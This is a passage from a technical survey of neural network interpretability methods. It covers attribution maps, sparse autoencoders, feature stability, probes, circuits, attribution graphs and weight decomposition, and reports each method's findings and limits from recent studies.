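Recent work has mostly found limits to where the theorem applies, not ways around it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested integrated gradients on a mixture of experts, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the line from the baseline to the input, and gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in the output. Even with 200 steps along the line, the sum of the scores was typically off by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed. Integrated gradients are therefore not complete on this model, so the theorem doesn't cover them there, though that alone doesn't make them reliable.

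*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers robustness guarantees that work with any attribution method. But a robust map can still be uninformative, like the constant map for modular addition. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another negative result, for inputs that carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on different inputs from such a group, so no single ranking of the inputs can be faithful to all of the models. This is less of a problem when the goal is to explain one particular network.

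### Attribution in text

A language model's attribution maps are easy to misread because the words it has already produced become inputs for the next word. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we ask which tokens helped to predict "noir", much of the score may go to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. To find where the meaning of "noir" came from, we should hold the French words fixed and score only the English ones. "Black" should then get the highest score.

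Nguyen computed attribution maps for 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. The maps were not restricted to the prompt, so the question's low share doesn't show that it hardly mattered. Restricting them to the prompt also changed about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit reordered the scores too.

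The scores still contained useful information. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the model's support for its answer fell faster than with a random order in 91% of cases. Restoring tokens in order of their scores did better than a random order in 78% of cases. Because both tests change the input, they give direct evidence that the highlighted tokens mattered.

### What people learn from heat maps

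For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs with captions written across them. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

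Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from heat maps. They showed 64 people how a classifier had handled some pictures, then asked them to predict whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in similar new ones. People who saw heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% of the time for those who didn't. The maps helped people notice particular details that the classifier was sensitive to, but people still couldn't predict its answers well.

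Müller reviewed 68 such studies found by early 2024, all on images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% reported no effect and 30% reported harm (one study can report several outcomes). Even badly distorted maps usually didn't make people perform worse, which suggests that many of the tasks didn't require the information in the maps. Müller concludes that maps help mainly when people need to understand a network's errors and the cause lies in a particular part of the image. They are of little use when knowing which part influenced the network doesn't reveal what it detected there. The evidence is uneven, since only about half of the studies reported statistical tests.

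### Catching a network that uses the wrong input

Sometimes it is enough to know which inputs a network uses. Suppose that in the training data for modular addition, a third symbol c always equals the answer. One network learns to add a and b, while another learns to copy c. Both get every training example right. If we draw unknown inputs independently at random, the adding network's Shapley values are 0.496 for a, 0.496 for b and 0 for c. The copying network's are 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.991 for c. The second map shows that the copying network hasn't learned to add.

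This depends on how we fill in the unknown inputs. If we choose them to match the training data, then knowing c fixes the sum of a and b, so the adding network also gets the answer right whenever we know c. The two networks then have identical maps, so the method doesn't reveal the fault we were looking for.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe earlier experiments of this practical kind. In one, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing its maps. In another, people saw which words a text classifier relied on and removed those that seemed unlikely to matter in new texts, and after several rounds the classifier became more accurate. This experiment had no comparison group without maps, so we don't know how much the maps contributed.

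### Scores for combinations of inputs

One way to repair the format is to score combinations of inputs as well as single ones. A simple interaction score for a and b is

I(a, b) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅),

where ∅ means that we know neither input. For modular addition this is 1 − 1/113, or about 0.991, which shows that each number is useless without the other. The ordinary Shapley values don't show this. But the interaction score is also the same for every pair of inputs, and the same for subtraction.

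Scoring pairs isn't always enough. If a network adds three numbers modulo 113, knowing any two of them leaves the answer as uncertain as before, so this formula gives every pair a score of zero. The effect appears only in the score for all three together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, more than 166 million triples, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of all sizes. A full list of interaction scores would contain the same information as a table of the network's output for every combination of known inputs, so it would lose the brevity that makes attribution maps attractive.

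## Sparse features

An attribution map scores the parts of an input but doesn't describe what the network computes from them. That requires saying what the activations stand for. The simplest way is to give each neuron a meaning. This works in the distance network, where neuron A holds x − y whenever that is positive, but it often fails in language models because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

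One explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. This can work if only a few of the properties occur at once. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record whether a text is legal, angry or French. It could store "legal" along the direction (1, 0), "angry" along (0, 1) and "French" along (0.6, 0.8). Each direction then has a single meaning, but neither neuron does, because the first is active for both legal and French texts and the second for both angry and French ones.

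### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, one for each direction. Its decoder then uses f to build a copy of x, written x̂:

f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e and d. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive values too. Each column of D is one direction, and together the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Strictly, an entry becomes a feature only when someone gives it a meaning, but researchers also call uninterpreted entries features.

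Training tries to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S(f) is often the sum of the strengths and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

Without such a limit, a large dictionary could rebuild the same activation in many ways. In the two-neuron layer, the activation (3, 4) is 5 times "French", and also 3 times "legal" plus 4 times "angry". Both descriptions have zero error, but the strengths add up to 5 in the first and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours "French". That is correct if the text was French, but an angry legal letter in English could produce the same activation and would also be described as "French". The method relies on such coincidences being rare.

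### What a list of features asserts

A feature explanation describes an activation as a combination of named features in certain amounts, plus an error. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most or by having a language model write the label.

The first test is reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, of which 35 to 44 were active at once on average. They then replaced the layer's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. On a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and keeping the originals scores 100%, the smallest dictionary scored 91.5% and the largest 98.0%. The smallest dictionary's score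 falls to 87.6% if the average activation is used instead of zeros to set the 0% mark, so this measure depends on the choice of ablation, as circuit scores do.

Researchers test a feature's label by intervening on the feature, since reconstruction doesn't test labels. Ablating a feature subtracts its share of the activation, and steering increases that share or holds it at a chosen strength. If the label is right, the output should change to match. Results on practical tasks are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which ablating features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and another in which holding features at fixed values was worse than other methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

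As with any component, a successful intervention shows that the feature matters, but not how the network computes or uses it.

### A list of ingredients is not an operation

Suppose we have an ideal dictionary for a network that adds a and b modulo 113. It has 113 features for each of a, b and their sum, or 339 in all. On the input (60, 70), the features "a is 60" and "b is 70" are active in an early layer, and "the sum is 17" is active in a later one. Every activation has a short description with correct labels. The dictionary also passes intervention tests, because replacing "a is 60" with "a is 61" changes the output from 17 to 18.

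But the dictionary doesn't contain the addition. To state the step from the first two sets of features to the third, we would have to list the sum for each pair of numbers, which takes a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. This table is as long as the list of the network's inputs and outputs, which we had before we looked inside the network.

The step can't be a weighted sum of the features followed by a threshold, either. Suppose "the sum is 17" turned on whenever g(a) + h(b) exceeded some threshold t, where g and h are the weights from the features for a and b. There are 113 pairs that add up to 17, and together they use each value of a and each value of b once. Adding g(a) + h(b) over these pairs therefore gives the total of all the weights, which must exceed 113t. The 113 pairs that add up to 18 also use each value once, so they give the same total. But the feature should stay off for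 all of these pairs, so the total can't exceed 113t. This is a contradiction, so the network must compute something in between that this dictionary leaves out.

The dictionary also leaves out the order of the numbers. It lists 60, 61 and 5 as separate entries, without showing that 60 is closer to 61 than to 5. A short rule for addition has to use that order. A dictionary of a language model's features can leave out similar structure. In one model, ten features each cover part of a curve that encodes how many characters a line contains so far. Researchers can recover some of this missing structure by building graphs of how features influence one another.

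### Whether features are the units of computation

A strong version of the feature hypothesis is that a network computes entirely by combining features that each have one meaning, so a large enough dictionary of features would describe the whole computation. A weaker version is only that networks store many meaningful properties along directions. Considerable evidence supports the weaker version, but the weaker version doesn't imply the strong one.

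One reason for doubt is that some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, which may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, an autoencoder might find its direction, but nobody could work out what the variable did from the texts that activated it without first knowing the procedure.

A system can also behave as if it knew something that it doesn't store anywhere. A chess program may rank one move above another because of thousands of positions it examined while searching ahead. It stores the ranking but may have no variable for the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A language model may not search like a chess program, but the example shows that a list of stored variables can be an incomplete account of what a system does.

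Finally, citing a feature often postpones the explanation. If we say that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", we still don't know whether it checks the alphabet or the grammar. The two methods would give different results on Persian, which uses a version of the same alphabet.

Features can be useful despite these arguments. A feature that isn't a step in the computation may pick out a group of inputs that the network treats alike. An engineer who knows the groups can test the network one group at a time, which is far less work than testing every input. But the groups may not predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs, because the network doesn't use them.

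### Dictionaries of different sizes

If networks had one true set of features, a large enough dictionary should find it. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members don't break down into smaller units. They tested for such a set by moving features between their eight dictionaries.

Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes reduced the reconstruction error, which meant that the smaller dictionary had been missing the information in that feature. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it. The smaller dictionary's average error was 2.70 on inputs where this feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. In other cases the error rose, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same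 information and adding the feature counted it twice.

Some of these overlapping features came from splitting. In earlier work, one feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) had become three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues also found features that resembled several features in a smaller dictionary at once, as if those had merged. The sparsity penalty can produce such combined features. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine features, it can have one for each combination, so only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining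 anything.

Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries to see whether large features break down into smaller ones. This autoencoder described each direction with about four of 2,304 "meta-features". The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

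Such a breakdown could be an accident of geometry. In the two-neuron layer, "French" is exactly 0.6 times "legal" plus 0.8 times "angry", though French texts are neither. Judging by the 73% result, the parts are usually more sensible than that. But the meta-features explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they left out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

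### Features in random networks

A feature may have a clear meaning even though the network never learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature. Given that label and passages with certain words marked, it then judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, labels from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the larger ones, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores were close to chance only in a control where every word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

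The control suggests that an autoencoder can find a direction for a word in an ordinary random network because the word starts from the same vector every time, and random layers don't destroy that regularity. A label such as "the word 'cat'" is then correct. Consistent with this, features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few in both early and late layers, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words.

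Heap and colleagues found that a good label score isn't, on its own, evidence of anything the network learned. As with probes, researchers have to compare that score with scores from random copies of the network. Heap and colleagues don't claim that features from trained networks are meaningless.

### What stays the same across training runs

An autoencoder begins training with random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations can end up with different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 46 degrees. That is a close match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

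By this measure, 52.2% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. Unstable features were active less often, and more often had labels about fragments of words, capitals or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% instead of disappearing.

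A subspace (a flat part of activation space, such as a plane through the origin) fitted to the unstable features of one run also fitted those of other runs well, so these features weren't just noise. This can happen because many pairs of directions describe the same plane. Similarly, two maps can cover the same town even if one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses north-east and south-east.

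Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in GPT-2. The unstable features in GPT-2 also spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, by one measure of effective dimension, so finding their subspace doesn't narrow the possibilities very much.

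Hu and colleagues cite these results as a case where an explanation holds at one level and changes at another. Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but labels could still score well.

An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the type in the main experiment. Even a stable dictionary can omit the operation that the network performs. The 339 features for modular addition could reappear in every run, and we still wouldn't know from them how the network adds.

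### Comparison with simple probes

If features are close to the variables a network uses, they should make it easier to read information from its activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this using activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper headline had been on the front page. They trained some probes on up to 128 features, chosen because their strengths differed most between the two answers. They trained others on the raw activations with standard methods such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability.

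For each task, the researchers picked the probe that did best on a validation set and scored it on separate test data, once with feature probes available and once without. A feature probe was the best choice for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having feature probes available slightly lowered the average test score. Feature probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, unevenly divided between the two answers or partly mislabelled.

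Feature probes often did worse than logistic regression when the inputs changed. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at identifying English texts that contained the phrase, where 0.5 is guessing. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations, because it mostly detected the English phrase rather than the concept.

An earlier study found a small advantage for feature probes when they used features from every word of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, feature probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use every word too.

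This is stronger evidence against features as a practical tool for classification than against features as a description of the network. With enough labelled examples, logistic regression can find any useful direction by itself, so even a perfect dictionary might add little. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even knowing the network's true variables might give only a mild advantage.

### Finding variables that nobody looked for

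The main argument for sparse autoencoders is that they don't need labelled examples. A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces directions that people can then look through for something unexpected.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, but when the researchers read these, most were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

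Logistic regression also flagged many of the bad labels, so the discovery didn't strictly require an autoencoder, but the researchers learned this only after the feature had led them to check. They also point out that an ordinary probe gives one direction for a whole task, while a dictionary can separate several properties that the probe would mix together. This seems a fair defence of using features to get ideas about a network. It doesn't depend on the strong version of the hypothesis, because a variable can be worth finding even if the network doesn't compute with it.

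### Features built from contributions

An autoencoder trained on activations may use much of its dictionary to represent things that barely affect the output. Suppose three neurons all have an activation of 3, but their weights to the output are 2, 0 and −1. They contribute 6, 0 and −3 to the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore train the autoencoder on contributions instead, a method they call CODEC.

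In a deep network, a neuron's effect passes through many later layers, so no single weight gives its contribution to the output. Melander and colleagues estimated this contribution by applying integrated gradients to hidden neurons instead of pixels. They ran ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images and added up the contributions within each channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image). They then built a dictionary from these sums. Each entry is a "mode", a group of channels that tend to push the output together.

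Although the autoencoder had no access to the image labels, its contribution modes matched particular classes of image more closely than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. For the class "black widow", the researchers removed the 2% of channels that the two best-matching modes weighted most heavily. The network lost most of its ability to recognise black widows, and its accuracy on other images hardly changed. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for identifying the channels that a class depended on.

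These ablations are direct evidence, which matters because the contributions are computed with an attribution method that has known weaknesses. The experiments cover image classifiers and models of the retina, so how well the method works on language models is still unknown.

A mode also gives more information about the output than an ordinary feature does, but it is still a list. In modular addition, we could use it to find which neurons push the answer towards 17 on the input (60, 70), but not to explain why changing 60 to 61 makes the network push towards 18.

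## Circuits and attribution graphs

Circuits show how features or modes affect one another, which a list of them leaves out. A circuit is part of a network drawn as a graph, with neurons, features or larger components as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Many researchers took up the format after *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that people can read algorithms directly from the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1.

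### Circuits made of shapes

In an image network, the weights on an edge between two features can form a small picture. InceptionV1 connects an early curve detector to a later one with a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position where the early detector might respond. When the two detect curves in the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. The later detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

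A later neuron detects cars in a similar way. It has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its patch and window detectors at the top, and negative weights from the same detectors in the opposite positions. In another circuit, one chain of neurons detects dogs' heads facing left and another detects dogs' heads facing right. The chains inhibit each other for several layers, then both feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

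These circuits are easy to follow because readers already know how the parts of a car fit together, and the weights have the same layout. They are also testable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing a weight. But Olah and colleagues left many small weights unexplained, and polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

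### A circuit made of attention heads

The parts of a language model have no such layout. The best-known early circuit in one is the set of 26 attention heads with which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues sorted these heads, which copy information from the tokens they attend to, into seven groups:

- Three *duplicate token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
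- Two *previous token heads* and four *induction heads* detect the same repeat in two steps. The previous token heads record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it. The induction heads look for that record from the second "John".
- Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the last word, "to", where it turns the next group's attention away from "John".
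- Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of that name, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident.
- Eight *backup name mover heads* take over if someone ablates the name movers.

The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. This process is easy to follow because it has few steps and each group of components has a simple function, even though nobody can picture it as a shape.

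Miller and colleagues later found that the circuit's faithfulness score depended heavily on the method of ablation, which made the result look less secure. The diagram also describes each head's role in words, without a rule for calculating what the head does. For example, it shows that the S-inhibition heads reduce the attention on "John", but not by how much, so we couldn't use it to calculate the score for "Mary".

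### Drawing a graph for one prompt

Wang and colleagues studied one sentence pattern. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to draw a graph for almost any single prompt, using features as nodes.

They start by training a *cross-layer transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what a layer does instead of copying its activations. A transformer's layers contain attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), and the transcoder imitates the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, then the feature strengths a(l) and the imitated output ŷ(l) are

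a(l) = σ(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l),

where E(l) holds the weights for reading, D(k→l) holds the weights for writing from layer k to layer l, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero.

Replacing all the MLPs with these imitations gives a *replacement model*. The best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

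To study one prompt more closely, the researchers add back whatever each imitation got wrong and freeze the attention weights at the values the original model used on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but it would match however poor the imitations were, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

Freezing these values makes each feature's input a simple sum. If an earlier feature has strength a and its weight to a later feature is w, the edge between them is a × w. A feature with incoming edges of 6, −1 and 0.5 has an input of 5.5, and it is active if its threshold is below 5.5. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the possible outputs and for the errors. The error nodes have no incoming edges, because the method can't explain where the errors come from.

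Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and label each group.

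Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph includes what the heads copied from one token to another but not why they attended to those tokens. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 also change where other heads attend, so a graph of this type would leave out a central step of that circuit.

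### The capital of Texas and the sum of 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

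The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for outputting a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features from a similar prompt, the model produced "Sacramento". They had chosen the groups and labels before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

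Some of these checks could not have failed. The procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Another case was the sum 36 + 59. The graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other found its last digit, using a feature that represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Suppose the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. Only 95 in that range ends in 5, so the two paths together give the answer, which neither could give alone. If the estimate allowed anything from 85 to 97, 85 would also fit.

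The "6 + 9" feature was also active in texts without a written sum, such as a citation in which the year of a journal follows from its volume number. The researchers suppressed the feature in several contexts and also replaced it with the "9 + 9" feature. The model's answers changed in ways that fitted the feature's supposed role.

This is a real discovery about a non-spatial computation, and few people would have guessed it from the carrying method taught in school. But the "6 + 9" feature is an entry in a lookup table, and the graph doesn't explain how the other path estimates the size of a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes addition in three other language models very differently, as an operation on numbers arranged in a helix.

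Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Other researchers can try the method on models with public weights, using a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Influence without a function

Other attribution graphs have the same gap as the addition graph. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. To compute the output, we need a *computational graph*, which specifies what each node does with its inputs.

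Suppose one node computes 2x from its input x, and another computes x² + 1. When x is 1, both output 2, and both outputs rise twice as fast as x. Many attribution methods multiply this rate by the input's value, so the edge from x to each node gets a score of 2. The two nodes' attribution graphs are therefore identical when x is 1, but when x is 3, the first node outputs 6 and the second outputs 10.

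In the graphs from *Circuit Tracing*, the edges into a feature add up to its input, so we can check the arithmetic for a given prompt. But the frozen attention weights and the errors come from running the original model on that prompt, so for each new prompt we would have to run the model again and draw a new graph.

For modular addition, we could draw a graph for each of the 12,769 inputs without ever stating the rule that connects them.

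The scores can also understate an influence, because gradients miss effects that have levelled off. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the gradient is close to zero, even if removing the cause of that attention altogether would shift it to other tokens.

### Splitting the weights into parts

One way to get closer to the functions is to explain the weights themselves. A transcoder is a different kind of network from the one it imitates, so it may reach the same result by other means. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact, even if the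 fact is spread over several layers. Removing the component should then not change the network's output on prompts that don't use the fact.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. This recovered the known parts of three toy networks, but the method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on real networks.

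Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the idea up to a small language model with a method they call VPD. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form u vᵀ. Given an activation x, each piece computes the number v · x and adds u, scaled by that number, to the matrix's output.

The first layer of the distance network shows what such a split looks like:

| | Weight from x | Weight from y | Needed when |
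|---|---|---|---|
| Piece for neuron A | 1 | −1 | x is larger |
| Piece for neuron B | −1 | 1 | y is larger |

This whole layer also fits into one piece, which reads x − y and writes it to A with a plus sign and to B with a minus sign. That piece would be needed whenever the inputs differ. VPD penalises pieces for being needed often, so it favours the split into two pieces.

VPD trains another network to predict which pieces can be removed for a given input. Removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once can hide mistakes in these predictions. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does. VPD therefore also removes the unneeded pieces in random combinations, wholly or partly, and searches for the combination that changes the output most. These tests also guard against lookup tables, in which a separate piece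 for every training input gives the right output when all the others are off. Such pieces would interfere with one another if some of them stayed on.

### What the pieces showed

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 pieces that the model uses, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they compared it with kept splitting features as their dictionaries grew.

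With only the needed pieces, though, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. In the worst-case test, 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination changed the model's predictions moderately, but after 320 steps they bore little relation to the original's. We don't know how much resistance to such a search an explanation needs, because a long enough search may exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice.

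The pieces also give reason to doubt that attention heads are the right units for a circuit. Researchers often identify a single head that attends to the previous token. In this model, two pieces produced that behaviour across several heads, and removing one of these pieces greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The GPT-2 circuit uses whole heads as nodes, so it could hide similar sharing between heads.

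Bushnaq and colleagues then drew attribution graphs with the pieces as nodes. On "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A graph of only six pieces seemed to explain this. One path carried the information that a princess is female, and the other detected a verb that a pronoun could follow. They compared it with a larger graph that they had built to withstand worst-case removals:

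| Graph | Only its own pieces on | Other pieces partly on, at random | Other pieces partly on, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small graph gives "her" a higher probability than the model does, which should make us suspicious. It includes the parts that promote "her" but omits those that suppress other words. The large graph is more faithful, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all of it. For a prompt in which the model has to close an angle bracket, the graph had 158 nodes. Even a simple prediction by a small model can therefore need more nodes than most people could follow.

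The researchers also edited the model by hand, which is the test Olah and colleagues had proposed for circuits. They picked a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to write ":o". The edit had some unwanted effects on other text, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and the researchers had picked an unusually easy case. Still, they predicted the edit's effect from what the piece reads and writes, which they could not have done from an attribution score alone.

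Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are also attribution graphs. They know what each piece does to the activation it receives, but several pieces can feed the same neuron, whose non-linearity mixes their effects. Describing those mixtures is the main step still missing.

### Counting paths through many layers

Adding layers also makes a network harder to explain because it multiplies the paths from input to output. A network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons has 784 × 128¹², or about 10²⁸, such paths. Even if we knew the strength of every edge, we might not know how these paths combine.

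Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give each path its own score. They apply integrated gradients to whole paths. For a path from input a through neuron c to output d, the score is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂d/∂c) × (∂c/∂a) × (da/dα) dα,

where α again moves the inputs from the baseline to their real values. The path scores are complete, like those of ordinary integrated gradients, and adding up only the paths through one neuron gives that neuron's contribution.

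One of their examples computes d = a + b − a × b, where c holds the product a × b. With a = −1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 3. The direct path from a scores −1 and the path from a through c scores 1, so the total contribution of a is zero. A map of the inputs would make a look irrelevant, but the paths show two effects that cancel. The total of zero can still mislead, as Shapley values can, because setting a to 0 would change the output from 3 to 2.

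Liu and colleagues find the strongest paths without listing them all by building paths one neuron at a time. They calculate the highest score that any completion of each unfinished path could have, and always extend the path for which this score is highest. Once a finished path scores higher than any unfinished path could, no stronger path remains to be found. In their tests, the running time grew in proportion to the number of paths requested.

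Researchers used the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of its 16,384 paths to the output were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. In a model of a mouse's retina, where the researchers grouped neurons by cell type, 3 of the 256 paths were enough to approximate what one cell was responding to at a particular moment.

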